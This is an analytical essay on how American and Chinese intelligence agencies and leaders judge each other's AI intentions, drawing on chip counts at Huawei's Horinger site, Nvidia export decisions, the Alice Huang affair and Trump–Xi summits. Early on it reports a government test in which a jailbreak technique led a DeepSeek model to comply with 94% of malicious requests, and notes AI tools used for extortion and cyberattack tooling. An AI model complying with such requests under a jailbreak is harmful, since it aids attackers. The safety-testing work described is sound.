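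ODNI is supposed to combine all this. Gabbard's 2025 statement for ODNI described the annual assessment as the joint view of 18 intelligence organisations, drawing on open sources and the private sector as well as secret collection. ODNI has had an Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology, which an article in The Cipher Brief proposed turning into a larger centre that could plan collection and produce its own analysis. The article also said that analysts needed burdensome approvals before they could speak to American companies, because the agencies treated such conversations as intelligence collection.

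The Commerce Department tests the models themselves through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were ahead, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

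Unlike a satellite photograph, this evidence comes from a test that evaluators can repeat, and a Chinese company that releases its weights cannot stop them. But the test covers only models that the company chooses to release, and a model that is easy to misuse may just as well come from a careless developer as a hostile one.

Congress can demand documents and classified briefings, though it does not usually collect its own measurements. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Over seven months, the committees obtained records and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the companies used the models for customer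 assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees also relied on a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, and attached a classified annex to their report.

The joint report makes much stronger claims about China's intentions than the threat assessments do. One of its main findings is that China distributes open-weight models as a strategy to make other countries dependent on its technology. The committees cite a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" and state investment in developers that are losing money. They also cite researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

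This evidence shows that the Chinese government supports open models and wants them to spread abroad. It is weaker evidence that the goal is to make other countries dependent on them. Researchers at a state academy may be describing a policy, proposing one or trying to please their superiors. Companies in many countries sell at a loss to win customers and raise prices later. The committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This would fit a strategy of withdrawing something others depend on, but it would also fit a government worried about giving away its best technology.

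The lawmakers' reasoning resembles that of Yarhi-Milo's leaders more than that of her agencies. The foreword opens by saying that America "has seen this movie before", and compares the models to Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones. It then asks readers to think of the chatbot that rebooks their trip. The headline of the announcement, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted". *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026), a news report on another of the Select Committee's investigations, quotes its conclusion that Beijing wants "control of the full AI stack". The documents from both investigations rely heavily on vivid comparisons and a settled theory of the adversary, but politicians wrote them to persuade the public, and they may not reveal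 how those politicians reached their views.

AI companies, which can see who is using their models, supply some of the most detailed information. The joint report refers to federal investigations that found Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American systems. It also cites an American developer's finding that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a restricted American model from five months earlier. NIST had called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released so far.

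Company reports reach the top of the intelligence community too. In March 2026 Gabbard told senators about an August 2025 operation in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort money from governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Her description matches a case Anthropic made public that month. Defense One's article called the operation China-run, but Gabbard's prepared statement did not attribute it to any country. American developers compete with the Chinese companies they report on and may benefit if Washington restricts those rivals. This is a reason for CAISI to repeat the developers' tests, though their findings may still be right.

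Private researchers publish figures that the agencies may also be compiling in secret. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks models, computing capacity by country and chip imports. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, September 2026) estimated that Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) uses a much broader measure, which runs from raw materials and energy to phones and applications and includes the makers of gas turbines. A count of advanced chips favours the United States, while a measure that gives more weight to minerals or electricity makes China look stronger.

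Nobody outside government knows how much these private counts duplicate official work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a private estimate of China's AI chips, expresses hope that Washington "secretly maintains a credible estimate" of its own.

### New instructions since 2025

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and foreign systems. In the AI Action Plan, published that July, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, including how closely they follow Chinese Communist Party positions. It also told the intelligence agencies to work with CAISI and the Department of Energy to collect and share information about foreign frontier AI projects. The plan called for the government to keep comparing how widely American and rival national security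 organisations use AI.

In August 2025, however, Gabbard announced that ODNI would cut its staff by more than 40%. The cuts might speed up the work, or they might leave nobody to combine a CAISI test score with a satellite image and an intercepted call. Their effect on the study of Chinese AI is not public.

These changes could test Yarhi-Milo's theory. She expects agencies to start relying on new indicators as they gain expertise in them. If agencies follow the Action Plan's instructions, later assessments should draw on test scores and adoption rates, and judgments about Chinese aims should begin to change with those figures. The 2026 assessment mentioned adoption but didn't measure it. It came out only eight months after the plan, which gave agencies little time to hire specialists and build up records.

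### Counting chips at Horinger

Data centres are probably the part of AI that an agency with long experience of watching missile silos can monitor most easily, because they are large, they don't move, and they give off heat. Epoch AI's study of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia shows how much an outsider can learn from commercial satellite images and public documents.

The Horinger campus has three zones, all with similar three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, began by looking at the cooling equipment. AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, so they need far more cooling. They excluded the northern zone because it had few cooling towers. In the other two zones, they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment. They used the type, size and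 number of the units to calculate how much heat each building could remove, and therefore how much power its computers could use. The total was 286 megawatts.

They then had to work out which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while a satellite is photographing it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a data page with a dated history of the site, also mentions cars parked outside one building. By August 2026, three of the four were in operation. Epoch AI applied a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area, which gave an estimate of 170 megawatts for the three.

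No satellite can see which chips are inside. For this, Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after their sale. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. To compare these with American hardware, they converted them into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the newer chips come to

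*105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents.*

The older chips bring the total to about 81,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity.

Cottier and Bye's 90% interval for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3% and 12% of its capacity. The main conclusion holds across that range, because even at the top of it the American site is eight times as large. An error in the sales figures or the four-month delay would matter more to someone estimating which models Huawei could train there.

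Comparing two sites also does not show how the two countries compare. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which suggests that Horinger is close to the largest site China has. They could have missed a site, particularly if its owner wanted to hide it. China could also spread its chips over many smaller sites.

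Epoch AI expects the fourth building to start up in December 2026, bringing the site to about 104,000 H100-equivalents, and a fifth to open in early 2028. The forecast depends partly on Chinese announcements. A local government notice provided the fourth building's completion date, and the fifth should reportedly hold 100,000 newer Ascend chips. If the authorities stopped publishing such notices, satellite images would still show the buildings, but the dates and chip counts would be less certain.

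The estimate provides almost no evidence of what China intends. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to American export controls, so the site's modest size may reflect a shortage of good chips rather than modest ambitions. The equipment can both train large models and run them for customers, and Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many different users. To find out whether the Chinese army is one of them, an analyst would need contracts, intercepted messages or a source inside Huawei.

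## What has reached American presidents

Nobody outside the White House knows how much of the agencies' work on Chinese AI a president reads. Yarhi-Milo could check Carter's diary and Chamberlain's letters to his sister, but the equivalent papers for Joe Biden and Donald Trump are closed. The evidence for these two consists of press reports, many of which rely on anonymous officials with a grievance, and their public remarks, made with voters, investors and foreign governments listening.

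Such evidence can show that a president received some information and what he said about it. It is much weaker evidence of why he believed it, which is what the subjective credibility hypothesis is about. So each episode needs checking against more ordinary explanations, such as a trade deal, a lobbying campaign, an election, or a sound interpretation of something China did to its own real disadvantage.

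### Formal briefings

Presidents normally receive classified intelligence through the President's Daily Brief, a summary that ODNI coordinates and that an intelligence officer often presents in person. Politico counted 12 of these presentations between Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and early May, which is less than one a week. The White House replied that he was in constant touch with his national security team. His habits may have changed since May.

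NBC News reported in the same period that Gabbard was considering ways to tailor the brief to Trump, including a video version in the style of a Fox News broadcast. Her office called the report false. If it was true, the people responsible for informing the president saw vividness much as Yarhi-Milo does.

A president who skips briefings can still learn what the agencies know. The most important intelligence about AI that Trump is known to have received came through Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser, in a memo and in a conversation on the president's plane. This gives Rubio a good deal of influence over which warnings reach Trump, and how.

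### A film at Camp David

The best-known story about vivid information and AI is that Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend. The Associated Press reported it on 30 October 2023, the day he signed an executive order on AI safety. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with Biden and told the AP that if the president had not been concerned about AI before, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard what voice cloning could do.

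The film at most strengthened a concern Biden already had. It opened in July 2023, after he had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and met the heads of the leading AI companies in May 2023. His staff spent the early summer negotiating safety commitments with them. Reed didn't claim that Biden regulated AI because of the film, though people often retell the story that way. Reed also had a reason to tell it that day, since it made a long and technical order sound like something the president cared about.

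China also plays little part in the plot. The episode suggests that vivid material can make a president more worried about a technology, but it provides no evidence of how he judged a rival's intentions.

### Jensen Huang and the chip decisions

Company executives are a more important channel, and among them Jensen Huang of Nvidia has the business that depends most directly on what Washington thinks of China. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI models. According to *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), Huang has argued to Trump and to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that if China can buy somewhat weaker American chips, it will have less reason to develop its own and will stay dependent on the United States. Caputo and Curi report that he has largely convinced both men.

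Huang has had plenty of access. Trump has invited him to several White House meetings and calls him the "Great Jensen Huang", according to Cameron (2026), in *What did Trump admin know about Nvidia spy claims?*. But his record in 2025 was mixed:

- In April he attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club, and NPR reported that the administration had dropped a plan to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The government restricted it within days.
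- In July he met Trump in the Oval Office. Less than a week later, Nvidia announced that it could resume H20 sales.
- In October he wanted permission to sell China a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line. The Wall Street Journal reported that Rubio and other senior officials told Trump this would endanger national security. Trump met Xi in South Korea at the end of the month and did not offer the chips.
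- In December, days after another meeting with Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, if the US government got 25% of the proceeds.

Huang's personal appeals were not enough on their own. He won two times out of four, and both wins have other explanations. In July Lutnick said that the H20 was part of a deal to secure Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. In December the president could point to the revenue. The October defeat is the most informative of the four cases because the advisers who opposed Huang prevailed even though his access was as good as ever.

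These decisions also don't show what Trump thinks of Chinese intentions. A president who was certain that Xi meant harm could still accept Huang's argument, since keeping an enemy dependent is a reasonable aim. Lutnick made the same case in July 2025 when he said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which is what the Select Committee now accuses China of doing to American companies. In Yarhi-Milo's terms, Huang's argument is a theory about how technology affects power, and Trump may have adopted it without changing his opinion of Xi.

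China's response tested the theory. When Trump announced the H200 decision, he said that Xi had "responded positively". The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy in January 2026, and in February Nvidia received licences for limited shipments. But Chinese government restrictions then held back sales (Mesa, *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized*, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had seen "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

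A country short of computing power gives up a lot when it turns down the best chips it can legally buy. The refusal is therefore a costly signal that Beijing wants to stop depending on American suppliers, which the sales were supposed to prevent. An observer who followed such signals would by now doubt Huang's argument. Bessent concluded instead that China was "probably many years behind", and the H200 was still on offer. The behavior thesis explains this poorly. A commercial explanation does better, because Washington loses little by making an offer that few Chinese companies take up, and it could still earn revenue.

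### The warnings about Alice Huang

In October 2026, The New York Times reported that American intelligence had linked Huang to a suspected Chinese agent. According to *Trump Asia trip* (Stanton, 2026), the agencies had concluded that China's Ministry of State Security recruited Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen, to gather information about him and possibly to influence Nvidia's position on chip sales. The two Huangs, who are not related, had an affair. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Federal investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed diverted any of those chips to China.

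Much of this remains unproven. Officials have not determined whether she spied, Beijing denies it, and the authorities have made no public finding against Megaspeed. Stanton writes that no public evidence shows that Jensen Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence, or that she influenced Nvidia's decisions or American export policy. In his opening statement to Congress, Huang denied sharing confidential information with her. CBS News published the statement in *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*.

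Trump's response to the warnings is relevant to the selective attention thesis. i24NEWS's *Trump was briefed on Alice Huang's reported links to Chinese intelligence* (2026), which summarises the Times's reporting, says officials told him at least twice and he declined to intervene. They first told him in late 2025. The next spring, Rubio oversaw a highly classified memo about the relationship, which went to a few senior officials before Trump's trip to Beijing in May. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was not on the original list of executives for that trip, but when reporters noticed his absence, Trump invited him to join Air Force One at a refuelling stop in Anchorage. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Commerce Department received national security warning on Nvidia CEO affair*, report that Rubio warned Trump in person on the plane before it landed there, but Huang still came aboard.

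On 14 May, while they were in China, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. Some of the licences dated from before the memo, so neglect of the warning cannot explain them all.

Trump gave a different account on 9 November, saying he had not heard about the allegations at the time of the May trip. When a reporter asked whether he had seen the memo, he replied that someone might have mentioned it, but that "it didn't make much of an impact on me". Huang had told him that day that he had no idea the woman was a spy, and Trump said, "I really believe him."

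This looks like a good example of Yarhi-Milo's argument, because an agency's report doesn't sway the president but a phone call from a friend does. Chamberlain said much the same about Hitler's promises.

But it fits the part of her hypothesis about vividness rather poorly. The memo was about a love affair, a suspected spy and a man Trump knew well, which is much more concrete and personal than a table of missile numbers. If vividness decided what leaders remember, he should have remembered it. His existing good opinion of Huang explains his reaction better, and that belongs to a different part of the hypothesis.

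Trump could also have believed Huang without rejecting the intelligence, since she could have been an agent without Huang's knowledge. Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst, told Mesa that he did not think Huang was a witting agent of influence even in the worst case. Mattis also said that it takes time to turn a tip into something officials can act on, so Trump was not necessarily ignoring his agencies if he did nothing about an unproven lead in late 2025.

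Trump also had reasons to play the warning down. If he admitted remembering it, he would have to explain why he took Huang to Beijing. Nvidia had promised $25 million towards his White House ballroom, and Senate Democrats were already connecting the gift to the chip sales. Mesa points out that the reporting does not show that the donation influenced any decision, or even whether it came before or after the first briefing. The officials who say they warned him also had their own reasons to talk, because by November they were losing a long fight with Lutnick.

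### Who was in the room on 5 November

That fight is the best available evidence of how advice about AI reaches Trump. Caputo and Curi reconstructed one day of it from six sources, some of whom had heard the discussions themselves.

On 5 November 2026, Bessent, Rubio, Lutnick, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met in the Situation Room. Bessent asked Lutnick why his department had not put export controls on companies that officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, Megaspeed in particular. The others took Bessent's side. Lutnick said he needed to check with the president, so they went to the Oval Office. Trump called Elon Musk, who agreed with the majority. Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war. The others answered that China was already doing to the United States what he feared. Trump said, "Let's get it done."

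Trump had approved similar action in May and August, but the Commerce Department had not carried it out. One official said that Lutnick had previously met Trump alone to change his mind. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. The department tightened the rules on 16 November and included overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

Trump chose controls when the whole group was present, but if the official is right, he wavered after a private talk with Lutnick. China did nothing between these conversations that would explain the shift, but the people talking to him had changed. This resembles the siloed system Jost describes, and it gives an advantage to whoever speaks to the president last.

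Public pressure may explain why the third approval took effect when the earlier two had not. By then the scandal was widely reported, and the Republicans had just lost heavily in the midterm elections. Pressure is a weaker explanation for the president's approval in May. A short-selling firm, Culper Research, publicly questioned Huang's closeness to Alice Huang that month, as Cameron notes, but the intelligence claims did not come out until October. The argument that persuaded those in the room in November was about Chinese conduct, which gives the behavior thesis some support. The president's phone call to Musk may mean that he trusts people he knows over his officials, but Musk was repeating what most of the officials had said, so the call doesn't show whose advice mattered more.

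Huang resigned on 12 November and had his job back before the end of the month, after Trump campaigned for him. Raw Story's *Rubio 'particularly angry' after being cut out of Trump’s secret maneuver* (2026) relays a CBS News report that Trump left Rubio out of the effort. Trump explained that he had prevented a market collapse. Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion in value by 10 November, although Curi and Caputo attribute some of the fall to the election of Democrats who had promised to slow data centre construction. A president who watches the stock market would want Huang back whether or not he liked him, so the reinstatement is weak evidence of friendship.

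Jensen Huang's value as a source on China looks doubtful after his interview with two House committees on 1 December. He told them he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy. According to the majority's summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he also said he did not know or could not recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or why it had stopped selling to the company. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, said afterwards that Huang's "national security credibility has taken a serious hit". The Associated Press's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) reports that Huang left without comment.

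### Beijing and Washington

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Such meetings play a large role in Yarhi-Milo's theory, and her cases suggest a way to test it. If a meeting matters, the leader's view of the rival should change after it, not before, and he should cite what he saw and heard there.

Trump arrived in Beijing in May while his departments were describing China as an adversary. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that the State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms for satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. It also reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. The summit still went ahead, and the two leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship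 of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

AI was a minor part of the results. The leaders agreed to set up a Board of Trade, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes as apparently limited to "non-sensitive goods". That left out AI, advanced chips and export controls. Officials did discuss AI, though. Mueller (2026), in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, reports that when Bessent and Greer met a Chinese delegation in New York on 20 September, Bessent said they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing". At that meeting, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Chip controls were again not up for negotiation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed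 an AI incident alert system to China*.

Xi visited the White House on 24 September, and within two days there were three accounts of where the leaders stood on AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes two of them, Trump's post from the morning of the visit and the Chinese foreign ministry's official summary of the talks. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the third, a White House fact sheet released late on 25 September.

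| | Trump's post before the talks | Chinese readout | White House fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" |
| What to do about it | Leave it "exactly where it is" | Keep it under human control and jointly prevent misuse | Hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and open a channel for incidents |
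| The other side's position | "That is China's position also" | Trump wanted to "strengthen cooperation on AI" | Both countries established the dialogue |

Each government described the other as agreeing with it. Trump's claim about China's position is one of his few recorded statements about what Xi wants from AI. He made it before they met, and it does not match what the Chinese ministry published a day later. He also wrote that America's guardrail was the Justice Department, meaning that existing law was enough, but by the next night the White House had announced a dialogue and an incident channel.

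Bessent had proposed the alert system to the Chinese four days earlier, which suggests a more ordinary cause for the change than Xi's persuasiveness. China had not yet said whether it accepted, so the leaders' talks may have settled the matter, but the idea predated them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

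It is also unclear what they agreed to. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, while Trump uses it as a new name for AI in general. An "SI incident" might therefore include a cyberattack by an ordinary chatbot, or it might mean only something that no system can yet do. The fact sheet does not define the term, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear how serious an incident must be to use the channel or what a notification would contain. Kratsios added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

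A government gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a dialogue or a telephone line, so a hostile one could agree as readily as a friendly one. These measures may still be useful, because neither side wants a war over a malfunctioning AI system, and Farrell and Rabin argued that people can believe cheap talk when their interests coincide.

### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the news report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. He also wanted no illusions about their differences.

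Nine days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and hand-holding. Xi had gone to the airport to greet Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Xi said that Trump's efforts would "go down in history". Trump called Xi "my friend", spoke of their "very special relationship", and told him that they were "never going to have a problem" while both were in charge.

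That remark is the closest Trump came to judging Xi's intentions, and it closely fits what Yarhi-Milo's theory predicts. He treated peace as dependent on two men getting along, and did not mention chips, missiles or treaties. But he was speaking to Xi in front of cameras, shortly before asking him to "do more for our farmers". George Chen, a consultant who spoke to Ng, pointed out that a farm deal would help Trump in agricultural states after the midterms. A president who privately distrusted Xi might have used the same words to get that deal.

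Trump also called Xi a friend in his first term, during a trade war, so his warmth towards Xi did not come from the 2026 meetings. None of his reported remarks shows that any of the three meetings changed his view of what Xi wants. In that respect he looks more like Chamberlain, whose meetings confirmed what he already thought, than like Reagan.

The main news on AI came from Bessent, who told CNBC on his return that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He described the agreement in three different ways. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would require human involvement when a drone picks a target, while the last would let the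 drone pick its own target if a person had launched the operation. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump's public message in Shenzhen was cooler. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology. Bessent said Trump did not ask Xi about Alice Huang. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had told CNBC beforehand that he did not plan to. Trump's silence doesn't show whether he believed the allegation, since he would have kept quiet even if he believed it but wanted to protect the trade talks.

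Bessent has spent much of the year negotiating with Chinese officials and leads the AI dialogue, so if personal contact generally softened people's views of a rival, his should be among the softest in the cabinet. Yet he pressed for chip controls on 5 November, and after Shenzhen he called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said he viewed the relationship from "a very realistic point of view". His job may account for some of this, since a Treasury secretary sees sanctions cases and hacking reports that a president does not see at a banquet. Personal contact may also have affected him less because Xi did not hug him and he negotiates with ministers.

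Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce expires on 10 January, so if Trump praises Xi's good faith afterward, it will be hard to tell whether he believes what he says or wants to preserve the truce.

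## Open-source evidence on what reaches China's leaders

Six sources helped reporters reconstruct what happened in the Oval Office on 5 November. Nobody has published a comparable account of a meeting in Zhongnanhai, the compound where China's leaders work. Xi Jinping seldom takes questions from journalists, his papers are secret, and Chinese officials who leak can go to prison.

Claims about what Xi knows therefore need sorting by the evidence for them. A claim is documented if an official statement, a published text or a well-sourced news report supports it directly. It is inferred if it depends only on an organisation's role, and unknown if it has neither kind of support. For example, China's intelligence ministry probably briefs Xi on American AI, but this is an inference from the fact that briefing him is part of its job.

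Even basic facts can be hard to establish. When the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), the intelligence ministry's think tank, got a new president, outsiders learned of it from an undated post on its website. Global Taiwan Institute's *Personnel Changes at the PRC's Organs for Taiwan Intelligence Analysis* notes that Chinese intelligence organs routinely leave such changes unannounced.

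### Routes to Xi and the Politburo

Information about American AI could reach Xi and the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, in at least nine ways.

| Route | What it gathers or passes on | To whom it reports | Has it brought Xi information about American AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) and CICIR | Secret intelligence, and research on foreign countries | The party leadership | Inferred |
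| Military intelligence | Foreign forces and weapons | The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs | Inferred |
| Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) | Foreign papers, patents and technical reports | The Ministry of Science and Technology | Unknown |
| Internal reference reports | News and analysis too sensitive to publish | Officials, according to rank | Unknown |
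| Party commissions on foreign affairs and on science and technology | Ministries' reports and proposals | The Politburo and its Standing Committee | Inferred |
| Politburo study sessions | Experts' lectures | The Politburo directly | Lecture on AI documented; its American content unknown |
| Academic advisers | Research, and talks with foreign experts | Ministries that commission their work | Inferred |
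| Company founders | Their own experience in business | Xi directly, at meetings | Documented for chip controls |
| Trade negotiators | What American officials tell them | Xi and the Politburo | Talks documented; reports to Xi inferred |

The MSS is China's main civilian intelligence agency, and CICIR does part of its analysis. *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR*, compiled in 2011 by the US government's Open Source Center (OSC), found that the institute studied the whole world but concentrated on the United States. CSIS, a Washington think tank, credits CICIR with "significant influence" on how Chinese leaders think about foreign policy. This may be true, but the claim rests mainly on reputation. *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center* (Aftergood, 2011) quotes the OSC profile, which attributed CICIR's high ranking among Chinese think tanks partly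 to its "perceived influence" in government.

The contents of one CICIR report did become public. *China's think tanks* (Lee, 2020) describes a May 2020 Reuters story about an internal paper, which warned that hostility after the coronavirus outbreak could turn relations with the United States into confrontation. The people who described the paper to Reuters said the MSS had presented it to Xi and other leaders. This is some evidence that CICIR's work reaches Xi, although it comes from anonymous sources and the paper was about the pandemic.

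Less is public about military intelligence. The armed forces' Joint Staff Department, which answers to the Central Military Commission, has an intelligence bureau, but what the bureau writes about American AI is unknown. Some military writers do publish their views. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Remler (2026) cites Chinese military commentators who argued in 2023 that Western AI could subtly influence its users because developers train it on data that reflects Western political values.

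China is much better organised to follow published science. Its monitoring system dates from 1958, with ISTIC as the central institute. CSET puts the workforce at some 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives across the country. A narrower count in CSET's *Open-Source Intelligence for S&T Analysis* gives more than 60,000 collectors and analysts. Hannas and Chang (2019) describe the monitoring as running around the clock and serving a wider effort to acquire foreign technology. Much of this work must go to engineers and local officials rather than national leaders. But CSET reports that China's top leaders take a personal interest in scientific intelligence and rely on it for national decisions. It is unknown which reports on American AI have reached them.

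Internal reference reports, or *neican*, are restricted bulletins that news agencies, institutes and ministries write for officials. Reporters can use them to pass on information that censors would remove from a newspaper. A leader who finds a report useful may write a comment in the margin. Institutes treat these comments as a mark of success, which gives authors a reason to pick subjects, and perhaps conclusions, that leaders will like.

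The party created its Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023. According to the Hoover Institution (2025), it is meant to give the party unified leadership of science and to hold organisations to account for their performance. IGCC (2025), a research institute at the University of California, sees it as part of Xi's tightening command of the science system. Judging only by what the commissions are for, ministries' reports on American AI would pass through this one or through the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs.

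The evidence is better for occasions when Xi meets people. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning, an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University. The official account gave Xi's remarks but not the lecture. Remler quotes Xi as telling the Politburo that month that China must use AI "to lead a paradigm shift in scientific research". Four days after the session, Xi visited an AI centre in Shanghai and spoke to technologists about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Both events could have made AI more vivid to him, but neither account shows that he learned anything about American intentions.

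Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025 is more revealing, because it offers a rare documented case of someone telling him how American export controls were working out. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, both attended. The party newspaper People's Daily reported that Ren told Xi that worries about China's lack of chips and operating systems had eased. Ren knew the subject at first hand, but he also ran the company that stood to gain most if Beijing backed domestic chips. Xi therefore had the same reason to be careful with Ren's advice as Trump has with Jensen Huang's.

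Academics have less access to leaders but more contact with Americans. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied a group of prominent Chinese AI thinkers who set up the country's AI safety institute. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. CISS also does commissioned research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. Its scholars can therefore tell officials what Americans have told them in person, though it is unknown how senior the officials who hear their impressions are.

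Information reaches China's leaders most directly through negotiators. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who sits on the Politburo, led the Chinese side in the September talks with Bessent in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devotes one sentence to AI and doesn't report what either side said, though He presumably told Xi more.

### How Chinese experts read American policy

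Chinese officials and scholars publish a lot about American AI policy. These texts show which signals educated people in China discuss and which interpretations the censors allow, but they don't show what Xi reads.

Export controls on chips have had the clearest effect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that the controls of the first Trump administration and of October 2022 and 2023 "sent shockwaves through China's Party-state system". He said they made officials prioritize domestic chip production (Chan, 2026). Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips had 41% of it by 2025, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" against the controls. Chan is an outsider inferring what officials thought from what they did, but the effort to rebuild an industry in response to the controls means China's leaders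 probably noticed them.

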